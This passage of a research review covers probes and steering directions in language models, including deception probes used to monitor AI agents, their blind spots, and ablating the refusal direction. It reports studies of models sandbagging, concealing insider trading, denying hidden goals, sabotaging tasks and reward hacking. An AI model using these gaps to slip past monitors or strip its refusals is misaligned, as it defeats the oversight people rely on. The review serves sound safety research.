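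Part of the improvement for families may come from scoring several directions together. The researchers scored each group of directions as a whole but scored ordinary latents individually, and a group of six directions can cover more of a family than a single latent can. When they reduced the groups to two directions, average absorption for families rose to 43.4%, almost as high as in the best ordinary SAE. For first letters, where they scored each direction separately, the same change raised average absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%. The first-letter result is therefore better evidence that the method itself reduces absorption.

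Matryoshka SAEs did best in SAEBench, but another type was the best of the ordinary SAEs for first letters in this comparison. The two comparisons used different models, and a ranking from one model may not apply to another. Karvonen and colleagues also found that results on the small model Pythia-160M differed from those on Gemma-2-2B.

Transcoders are related to SAEs, but they use sparse latents to predict the output of part of a model from its input, instead of rebuilding the same activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared the two at four layers of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 10, average absorption was 28.6% for the transcoder and 36.3% for the SAE, but at layer 18 it was 53.3% for the transcoder and 26.3% for the SAE. The spread around each average was between 13 and 30 percentage points. The researchers had not expected transcoders to reduce absorption,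 and these results give little reason to think they do.

Small differences between SAEs also deserve caution because benchmark scores can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested several SAEBench measures other than absorption. On two of them, scores for removing or isolating concepts fell as SAEs received more training. On several, which of four similar Matryoshka SAEs scored best depended on the random starting point of training. This kind of noise could explain a difference of a few percentage points from a single training run, but it is less likely to explain large reductions in absorption, such as those on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B.

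## Monitoring with probes that may read only part of a concept

The letter probes detected words that the letter latents missed, but researchers could train those probes with correct labels for every word. Deception is harder to label. Language models seldom deceive unprompted, so researchers usually have to instruct or pressure a model to produce examples, and a probe learns whatever separates those examples from honest ones. A probe used for monitoring has to detect deception in general, including kinds that no researcher has thought to produce.

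### How a deception probe learns

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a method for training probes, which several later studies build on. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They write the model's reply themselves and use the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", with both instructions. They record the activations during the reply and fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe has to make its prediction before the statement turns out to be true or false.

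Only the instruction differs within a pair, so the probe has to detect some trace of it in the activations. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this trace as an intent to deceive. It could also be a readiness to say untrue things, a way of playing a character, or just a sign that the word "deceptive" appeared earlier. All four interpretations fit the training examples equally well, as "orange" and "basketball" did in Freiesleben's example.

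In early tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging), the probe had an AUROC above 0.96. Its training examples were simple facts unrelated to either situation, so it had evidently learned something more general than a set of phrases.

But the probe also fired on some completely honest replies. Natarajan and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which probes of this kind often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. They also cite a 2024 investigation of a related classifier, which caught most lies but also flagged much that wasn't a lie. The researchers concluded that the classifier mainly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

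Both instructions ask the model to pretend, so a probe could not have told them apart by detecting pretence alone. But neither a deceptive character nor a novelist has to say what the model takes to be true. A probe that detected only departures from the facts could therefore do well on the training pairs and on many lies, but it would also fire on stories.

### How one part causes both misses and false alarms

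Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, and 50 of them are deceptive. Thirty of those contain an invented claim. The other 20 contain only true sentences but mislead the user by leaving something out. Of the 950 honest replies, 95 are stories, jokes or role-play.

A perfect detector of departures from the facts flags the 30 inventions and the 95 harmless fictions, so its recall for deception is 60% and its precision is 24%. Changing the threshold does not help, because the detector gives the 20 misleading omissions the same score as the 855 plain honest replies. A second detector for omissions would find those 20, but it would also flag harmless omissions in summaries and tactful replies.

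The first detector's AUROC is 0.75, counting ties as half. If deception were ten times rarer, with 5 deceptive replies in 1,000, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but only 3 of about 103 alarms would be real. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks replies, not how many of its alarms are real.

### Probes matched to the type of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill's default pair of instructions on ten deception datasets, using replies from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model. The average AUROC was only 0.689. On one dataset, where models were pressured to lie about well-known facts, it was 0.374, meaning the probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

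In one example, the model had to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honesty as deception when the model's role calls for a lie. If so, the probe was detecting a departure from what the role required, which can be deceptive or honest depending on the situation.

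To test whether better instructions would help, the researchers had another language model write 57 new pairs of instructions. Sixteen pairs targeted types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as bluffs, white lies and concealment. Seven were controls for harmless behaviour such as joking, and the other 34 expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words. The researchers trained a probe on each pair.

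The best single probe, which they chose using a small set of separate examples, averaged 0.721. When they instead took the best type-specific probe for each dataset, the average rose to 0.797. These are some of the results:

| What the model does | Default probe | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to convince a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
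| Doubles down on a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbags on a test of its abilities | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The average of 0.797 depends on hindsight, because the researchers picked each dataset's probe after seeing how all 16 had scored on it. The highest score would tend to look good even if the probes were equally accurate. To check how much of the gain was luck, they chose the top-scoring probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but finding the best one this way still requires labelled examples of the deception in question.

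In a fairer test, Natarajan and colleagues created a new dataset for each of the 16 types, so they knew in advance which probe should do best. The matching probe beat the default one on 12 datasets and was among the top three on 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. However, the prompts used to create each dataset reworded the matching probe's training instruction. Spontaneous deception may not fit a type so neatly, and an operator may not know which type to expect.

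An operator could run all 16 probes and raise an alarm when any of them fires. If each had a false-positive rate of 1%, up to 16% of honest replies would trigger an alarm. Holding the total to 1% would require much stricter thresholds, which would make each probe miss more of its own type.

The researchers trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The choice of instructions mattered most, explaining 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the selection of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the instructions explained 71.0%.

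Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than the content of a statement. The figures do show that a probe trained on facts about animals isn't necessarily limited to lies about animals. But the size of each share depends on how much the instructions or the lists of facts differed from one another. An instruction to spare someone's feelings is very different from one to forge evidence, whereas every list contained short factual statements. The small effect of the facts therefore doesn't show that varied training data is unimportant. A probe trained on long conversations or real attempts to mislead might behave quite differently.

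### Searching for the components that transfer

When a probe does badly on a new kind of deception, the activations may lack the information it needs, or the probe may be reading the wrong part of them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. They trained probes on honest and deceptive replies from role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. In the first, a model acting as a trader reported on its insider trading. In the second, it had to confirm what it had done. The third contained sandbagging.

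The role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on the confirmations, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then trained new probes on the three test datasets, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. On examples held out of training, the new probes scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The 100 components therefore held enough information to separate the replies, but the role-play probe had given weight to the wrong components.

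Yoo and Skapars next searched for components on which a role-play probe would transfer to a new dataset. They started with none and repeatedly added the component that most raised the probe's AUROC on the new dataset, stopping when no component raised it by more than 0.001. They fitted the probe's weights only on role-play and used the new dataset only to choose the components. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, and it raised the AUROC by more than 0.2 on the reports and on sandbagging.

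This search uses labelled examples from the dataset the probe is meant to handle, so an operator facing an unknown kind of deception could not use it. To choose components without those labels, Yoo and Skapars used a language model. For each component, they showed it the eight role-play replies with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The language model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was to hold in other settings. No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars trained a role-play probe on only the 19 components that scored 6 twice.

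| What the role-play probe could use | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components that a language model rated highest | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components from the search with labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The ratings recovered 78% of the search's improvement on the reports but only 25% on sandbagging. A probe restricted to the other 81 components did worse than the 19-component probe on all three datasets. So the role-play data contained a contrast that carried over to other settings, but ordinary training had mixed it with cues specific to role-play. The small networks similarly relied on a simple feature when more reliable ones were available.

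The probes trained on the test datasets might also detect only parts of deception. Yoo and Skapars trained a role-play probe using only the components that the sandbagging probe weighted most. This new probe did worse than chance on the sandbagging dataset. Some of these components may therefore indicate deception in one dataset and honesty in the other, or training on role-play may give them almost arbitrary weights. In either case, much of what the sandbagging probe relied on does not seem to indicate deception in both settings.

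The same doubt applies to Natarajan and colleagues' datasets. When they trained a probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Memorising the training examples can't explain these scores, because the probe was tested on new ones, but it could have used a cue that runs through the whole dataset. For example, if every deceptive reply follows an instruction to deceive, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. The scores show that something in the activations separates the two sets of replies, but it may not be deception. A control task would not reveal such a cue. A more direct test would be to train a probe on each dataset and test it on all the others.

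### Three explanations for poor transfer

The model may have no single representation of deception and may handle bluffing, flattery and concealment by separate mechanisms, as the fractured entangled representation hypothesis would suggest. A probe trained on bluffs would then miss concealment, no matter how many bluffs it was trained on. Detecting all deception would require a separate detector for each mechanism.

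The success of type-specific probes fits this, but other results from the same study fit it less well. Many of the probes did well on several of the new datasets, including those for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that different types share a signal. Natarajan and colleagues also compared the 16 probes' scores on the same replies and found that the probes fell into four groups. They took this as a sign that the model has a few directions for deceptive intent. But the groups don't match the meanings of the types very closely. The "forgery" instruction was to fabricate details or evidence, and the "counterfeit" instruction was to make up sources or evidence. Although these requests are nearly the same, the forgery probe was grouped with white lies and evasion, while the counterfeit probe was in a group by itself. The differences may depend as much on the wording of an instruction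 as on the kind of deception.

The model may instead represent deception as a whole, but in a form that a linear probe on a single layer cannot read. Deception depends on how the model's output relates to what the model represents as true and to the belief it aims to produce in the listener. A linear probe can add up evidence for each of these, but it cannot detect whether they match, just as it could not detect whether two units had the same value. If so, a more flexible probe should do better than a linear one trained on the same examples.

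Alternatively, the training data may be too narrow. With only two instructions and a list of facts, many cues could separate the examples, and nothing in the data penalises a probe for relying on the wrong one. If so, a linear probe should improve when trained on more varied examples, especially if they include honest fiction and misleading true statements.

These explanations can all be partly right. An engineer would respond to the first by running many monitors, to the second by designing a more complex probe, and to the third by collecting more data.

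### Richer data and larger probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tried both more data and more complex probes in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 conversations from 28 families of situations. About three-quarters of the conversations are existing ones with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false answer. Others come from games of deception, from models under pressure to lie, and from models playing disreputable characters. The researchers balanced the honest and dishonest examples and controlled for length so that the probes could not use it as a shortcut.

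The researchers also narrowed the probes' target to knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. This leaves out the intent to deceive and statements that are true but misleading. In most training examples, the conversation establishes the truth, as when the model contradicts a result that a tool returned. The researchers could therefore label these examples without separately working out what each model believed.

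The simplest of the four kinds of probe averaged the scores of linear probes on six layers, one per layer. The next replaced each linear probe with a small neural network that read the same token. The other two combined information from all six layers and every token in the last exchange. One, called EFC, used averages of the activations and how they varied together, and the other was a small transformer.

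Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful one. They labelled each step by the task it served. The probes had learned to detect falsehoods, but an agent can sabotage its user's work without stating anything false. So after each step the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer "No", which is true after an honest step and false after a harmful one. They then compared the probe's score for "No" with its score for "Yes".

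The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of these tasks and 0.980 on another. The best language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their private reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976. These differences are small, but AUROC averages over all thresholds and an operator has to choose one. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the EFC probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in harmful runs than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. The researchers set this threshold using the test data, so the rate of false alarms could differ on new tasks.

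The results support the explanation that earlier training data was too narrow. Performance on the agent tasks kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 conversations to 153,000, with no sign of a limit. On most of the larger models, even the linear probes came within 0.05 of the others. A linear probe trained on enough varied examples can therefore detect knowing falsehoods in very unfamiliar settings.

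Kimi K3 was an exception. On this model, the two probes that read the whole exchange scored 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the small neural networks and 0.89 for the linear probes. All of them were trained on the same data, so the linear probes were missing information that the activations contained. The comparison suggests that the larger probes did better both because they were more flexible and because they read more tokens.

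The monitored models also differ in size from those in the earlier studies. Every kind of probe did much worse on the smallest model in each family. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are small by current standards, so some of the poor transfer in the earlier studies may be due to the models. The added question may also make detection easier, because answering it requires a model to combine what it did with what its user wanted, and a probe may find the result easier to read.

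Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a stricter test, using cases in which the text alone can't show whether a statement is a lie. They studied eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one had it. The denials looked the same, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. A fragment feature that tracked typical phrases of denial could not have done this. An earlier study had found probes ineffective on seven of these eight models.

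How well a probe could tell a model's denials of its own goal from its denials of goals it did not have varied across the eight models. The AUROC was at least 0.90 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on a model trained to sandbag in mathematics. The researchers argue that this last model may not have believed it had the goal at the time. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when an example of the hidden behaviour appeared earlier in the conversation. That is reasonable evidence for their explanation, but such misses are hard to interpret because either the probe or the assumption about the model's beliefs could be wrong.

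Another of the models promoted a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only to business customers. When the model denied doing this, the probe caught 94% of the denials made to business customers, with a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of those made to users of the free service. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model takes on a character that does not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials as lies, but an operator relying on it to find hidden goals would still have missed this one.

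A much simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying a lie. This did about as well on the hidden goals, with a median AUROC over the eight models of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the small transformer. On these models, the information was available in the output probabilities as well as in the earlier activations. On the agent tasks, however, the best probes caught more harmful steps than this method at a false-positive rate of 1%.

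The probes detect knowing falsehoods well, but this doesn't show whether a model has a single representation of deception. A knowing falsehood is only one component of lying, and the probes' training data included almost no examples of someone misleading a listener with true statements. The probes might catch such a case if the operator asked the right question afterwards, such as whether the model had left out anything important, but the operator would have to know what to ask. On one set of agent tasks, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task because more general questions caused too many false alarms in long runs.

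Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. These probes also generalised well beyond their training data, and they caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed. To check what the underlying direction represented, the researchers looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about computer makers who design their machines to be fast only in speed tests. Although the direction came from simple examples of code, this text makes it unlikely that the direction tracks only programming terms. But top-activating examples can't show which kinds of reward hacking the direction misses.

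### Probes in production

AI companies already use probes to monitor their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring its internal agents, with activation probes as the lowest layer. Above them are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it further, an automated investigation and a human response. According to *Rogue AI agents*, the probes read the activations at every token the model produces and pass on anything that looks suspicious. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, describes similar systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind for detecting misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In both, a probe screens the traffic and a language model examines whatever the probe flags.

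Having a second language model review only what a probe flags saves computation, because the probe uses activations that the monitored model computes anyway, whereas the second model has to process the text again. The review also leaves people with fewer false alarms to check. If an agent takes 100,000 harmless steps and the probe wrongly flags 1% of them, there are 1,000 false alarms, most of which the second model could dismiss. But if the second model reviews only flagged steps, it can't catch deception that the probe misses. An operator can reduce this risk by setting a low threshold for flagging and by sending the second model a random sample of unflagged steps.

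In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One concern is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their outputs. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail.

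Some newer tools do not require an engineer to choose a concept in advance, so they can reveal things nobody had thought to train a probe for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped the company's researchers find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions may still be incomplete, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a faithful or complete account of any particular concept.

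## Steering with directions that may carry only part of a concept

A direction can detect a concept perfectly and still steer a model poorly. If the parts of a concept always occur together, a direction that captures only one part is enough to detect the concept, but changing the concept may require changing all of its parts.

### A concept with three parts

Steering either adds a direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, or removes it, giving h − (v·h)v when v has length 1.

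Suppose an image network represents a car as the sum of three parts: wheels, windows and doors. Their directions, e₁, e₂ and e₃, each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Every photograph shows either all three parts or none, so the activations contain e₁ + e₂ + e₃ for a car and none of the three for an empty road. The whole concept has length √3, or about 1.73, and its unit direction is u = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/√3.

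A probe that reads only e₁, the wheel direction, outputs 1 for every car and 0 for every other image, so its AUROC is 1. But adding αe₁ to the activations for an empty road moves them only α/√3, or about 0.58α, along u. It also moves them about 0.82α at right angles to u, towards a state with wheels but no windows or doors, which did not occur in training. Removing e₁ from the activations for a car leaves e₂ + e₃, whose projection on u is 2/√3, or about 1.15, two thirds of the original 1.73.

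The effect on the network's answer depends on how the later layers combine the parts:

| The later layers answer "car" if | Adding the wheel direction to an empty road | Removing it from a car |
|---|---|---|
| The parts add up to at least 1.5 | "Car" only if α is at least 1.5 | Still "car" |
| All three parts are present | Never "car" | No longer "car" |
| Any one part is present | "Car" | Still "car" |

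If the later layers require all three parts of the car concept, removing the wheel direction stops the network from recognising cars. If any one part is enough, adding the wheel direction makes the network answer "car". Either experiment would look like a complete success, even though the wheel direction carries only one part of the concept.

Real models may break every assumption in this example. The directions for different parts may overlap, so adding one also adds some of the others. Parts may differ in strength or occur separately. Later layers may rebuild a missing part from the remaining ones. These layers also usually rescale activations before using them, so adding a large amount of one direction weakens the rest of the activation.

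### Why the best detector may steer badly

In the example, all three parts are equally useful to a probe, but unequal noise can change that. Suppose the strengths of the three parts vary independently between photographs, and the standard deviation is three times as large for windows and doors as for wheels. The best linear detector divides each part's weight by its variance, so it weights wheels, windows and doors in the ratio 9:1:1. It therefore detects mostly wheels, and adding α times its unit vector moves the activations only 0.70α along u. The difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, is unaffected by this variation and points exactly along u.

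Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions, ranging from the difference in means to one heavily adjusted for variation, and tried each as a probe and as a steering direction. To compare the directions fairly, they set the steering strengths so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

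The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means. But the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference towards true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. A direction between the two steered better than either, but its advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

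*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison of methods, gave a similar result. It tested methods for detecting and steering towards 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

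| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the concept as its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means and the linear probe were equally good at detection, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. These scores don't isolate the effect of a direction carrying only part of a concept, though, because a direction can also score badly by making the text less fluent. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train these models to follow prompts.

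### Detecting a made-up subject without declining to answer

Detection can also succeed when control fails, because the two involve different concepts. For example, a model may represent that it doesn't know a subject and still answer questions about it.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about invented subjects, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions. Yet from the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about invented subjects from those about real ones.

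The researchers built a refusal direction from the model's output weights, which link directions in its activations to the words it may write. This direction favoured words such as "cannot" over words such as "Yes". They then measured its cosine with directions that detect invented subjects. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.12 for a detector also built from output weights and −0.06 for the difference in means. Unrelated directions in this model typically have cosines of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the detectors had little or nothing in common with the refusal direction.

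Adding the difference in means made the model refuse less often, although it was a perfect detector. An SAE latent that fired on 88% of the questions about invented subjects, and on none about real ones, had no effect on refusals even when the researchers amplified it 50-fold. But the detector from output weights cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

Galeone and colleagues then rotated this detector by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested it on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real subjects. It is unclear how much the rotation contributed, because the harder test did not include the original direction. In an earlier trial with 20 questions about invented subjects, the model refused 18 with the rotated direction and 17 with the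 original.

A low cosine between the directions that detect and steer a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour is hard to steer. Galeone and colleagues found one direction that could both detect and control whether the model put formatting marks around its output, yet a detector based on activations was almost at right angles to it. Many different directions can detect the same thing, so the angle between any one of them and the steering direction is weak evidence of whether the behaviour can be steered. Galeone and colleagues suggest testing whether the direction that controls a behaviour can also detect it. The formatting direction detected formatting almost perfectly, while the refusal direction detected invented subjects with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

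Sadeghi and Becker steered models with a direction for "unknown". They took the difference in means between questions that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts and questions that it answered correctly at least once. Adding this direction made the models decline more often, by 18–44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers had varied, but by only 2–5 points where they had kept giving the same wrong answer. The models had already declined most of the questions that the researchers used as examples of "unknown", so the direction may represent declining to answer more than ignorance.

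### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared detection and control of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained a scenario, a fact and a question about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also included an instruction to answer honestly, make something up (fabrication) or leave something out (omission). In the spontaneous set, it included a motive to deceive but no such instruction. For example, the model compiled safety logs for a factory that would face heavy fines if it reported a worker's injury.

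Luikham calculated deception directions as differences in means. At the reply tokens, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. The two directions therefore share a component, but each also contains much that the other lacks. Adding the instructed fabrication direction with strength α moves the activations about 0.52α along the spontaneous one, slightly less than the 0.58α in the three-part example.

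At the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008. A probe for spontaneous deception at this token also did barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on deceptive and honest cases) of 0.530, compared with 0.934 for a probe on the reply. Yet the directions from the last prompt token worked best for steering.

To test whether these directions could suppress fabrication, Luikham reran the spontaneous scenarios in which the model had made something up, subtracting a direction while the model answered. The table shows how many of the new replies no longer counted as fabrication.

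| Direction subtracted | Replies that changed |
|---|---|
| Instructed fabrication | 96.6% |
| Spontaneous fabrication | 86.2% |
| Random (average of six) | 35% |

The first two percentages match 28 and 25 out of only 29 scenarios, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Both are far above the 35% for random directions, though that 35% suggests that almost any disturbance can change some answers. A reply counted as honest once its fabrication score fell below 50 out of 100, so some of the new replies may still have misled the user by leaving something out.

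The best steering directions came from the last prompt token, even though a probe there could detect almost nothing, with an AUROC of 0.60 for spontaneous deception. This may be because a probe has to classify each case separately, while a difference in means averages over many. Two bell curves give an AUROC of 0.60 when their means differ by a little over a third of a standard deviation. That is too small a difference to classify single cases reliably, but averaging can still reveal its direction. Luikham then scaled the direction to a standard length and applied it at every token, so a faint signal could have a strong effect.

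The reply also contains traces of deception that has already happened, such as the false statement itself. These traces can help a probe detect deception, but they may not be what causes the model to deceive. Subtracting the instructed fabrication direction derived from the reply tokens raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, from 4.8 to 48. Subtracting the direction derived from the last prompt token raised it only to 7.3. The reply direction may therefore have included much that had little to do with deceiving.

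Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the other way around, but directions from instructed deception were generally better for steering in both settings. All of these results come from one model.

### Latents that detect and latents that produce

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes SAE latents that mainly respond to words in the input from those that mainly affect the words the model writes. For each latent, the researchers found the words that its decoder direction favours in the output. A latent has a high input score if it fires most strongly on those same words. It has a high output score if amplifying it after a neutral opening, such as "In my experience," makes one of those words much more likely.

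One latent in Gemma 2 2B fired on the word "primary" but had an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeatedly write "school", as though "primary" had just appeared. Another latent had an input score of zero, but amplifying it made the model write about hair. High input scores were common in the first half of the model's layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few latents scored high on both, and amplifying those could have unexpected effects. For example, amplifying a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

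Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model, leaving out latents with low output scores. The average steering scores at two layers were 0.546 and 0.470, about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. But Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so filtering improved their results by factors of only 1.9 and 1.2. The filter also removed concepts whose latents steered badly, which would raise the average even if the remaining latents worked no better.

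Latents that detect a concept well can also steer well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". On several of the site's forums, the matched latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA is a method of retraining a model with a small number of extra weights. Selecting latents without the output score made only a modest difference.

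Jørgensen and Hansen's matching method penalised false alarms much more heavily than misses, so it could select a latent that fired on only some posts about baseball and rarely on anything else. Such a latent could still steer well. Their scores are not directly comparable with those in AxBench, because their tags were simpler than many AxBench concepts and prompting also did better with these tags than with AxBench's concepts.

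Splitting and absorption can spread a concept over several latents, so amplifying just one may not be the best way to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour were not the best set for steering, and suggests adding related latents that splitting has separated. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that, among the model's own units, those that indicate a concept hardly overlap with those that promote related words in the output.

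### The refusal direction

Refusal provides the best evidence that one direction can control a whole behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found such a direction in each of several chat models by taking a difference in means. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing 100 varied harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

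This is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide. If refusal had several parts and any one of them were enough to produce it, removing one direction would not stop the model from refusing. So the direction was not just one of several interchangeable parts, at least for these requests. It could still have been one of several parts that the later layers need together.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that more than one direction controls refusal. It identified cones with up to five dimensions in models from three families. A cone here is the set of all combinations of several perpendicular directions with no negative weights. Removing directions sampled from a cone suppressed refusal. One would expect this if the later layers needed several components together, because removing any of them would then suppress refusal.

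Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete or requires abilities the model lacks. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any one of them at sufficient strength made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests.

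These two results are compatible. If 11 directions all have cosines of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.74 with their average. Adding any one of them with strength α therefore moves the activations about 0.74α along that shared average direction. The similarity in refusal rates may also be partly an artefact of strong steering, because the rates can't differ much when the model refuses almost everything.

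The directions did affect how the models refused. A direction from requests that treated the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, while one from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. With the direction for safety refusals removed, the models rarely refused on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in several other categories. The safety direction was therefore enough to produce refusals in general, but it did not carry everything the models relied on to refuse.

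Refusing a harmful request is also separate from judging that something is wrong. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between matched requests in OLMo-3 7B. Swapping a broad set of moral information produced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgements, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. The size of this gap is uncertain because the experiment used only 42 pairs of requests. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero, while the accuracy of the model's moral judgements fell only from 75% to 73%.

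In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refusal seemed to depend on broad moral information, and suppressing it lowered the accuracy of moral judgements from 75% to 60%. Removing a refusal direction can therefore stop both models from refusing, even though refusal depends on different information in each.

### What successful steering proves about content

If steering with a direction changes a model's behaviour, and random directions of similar strength do not have the same effect, then the model's later layers respond to that direction, which a probe cannot show. But steering does not show how much of the resulting behaviour the direction represents, because other parts of the model may supply the rest.

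Language models are especially good at filling in the missing parts of a concept, because they continue from the text so far. A direction that only made a reply begin with "Unfortunately" could lead to a complete, well-reasoned refusal. A direction that made a model more willing to write false statements could produce an elaborate lie if the prompt supplied a motive and someone to deceive.

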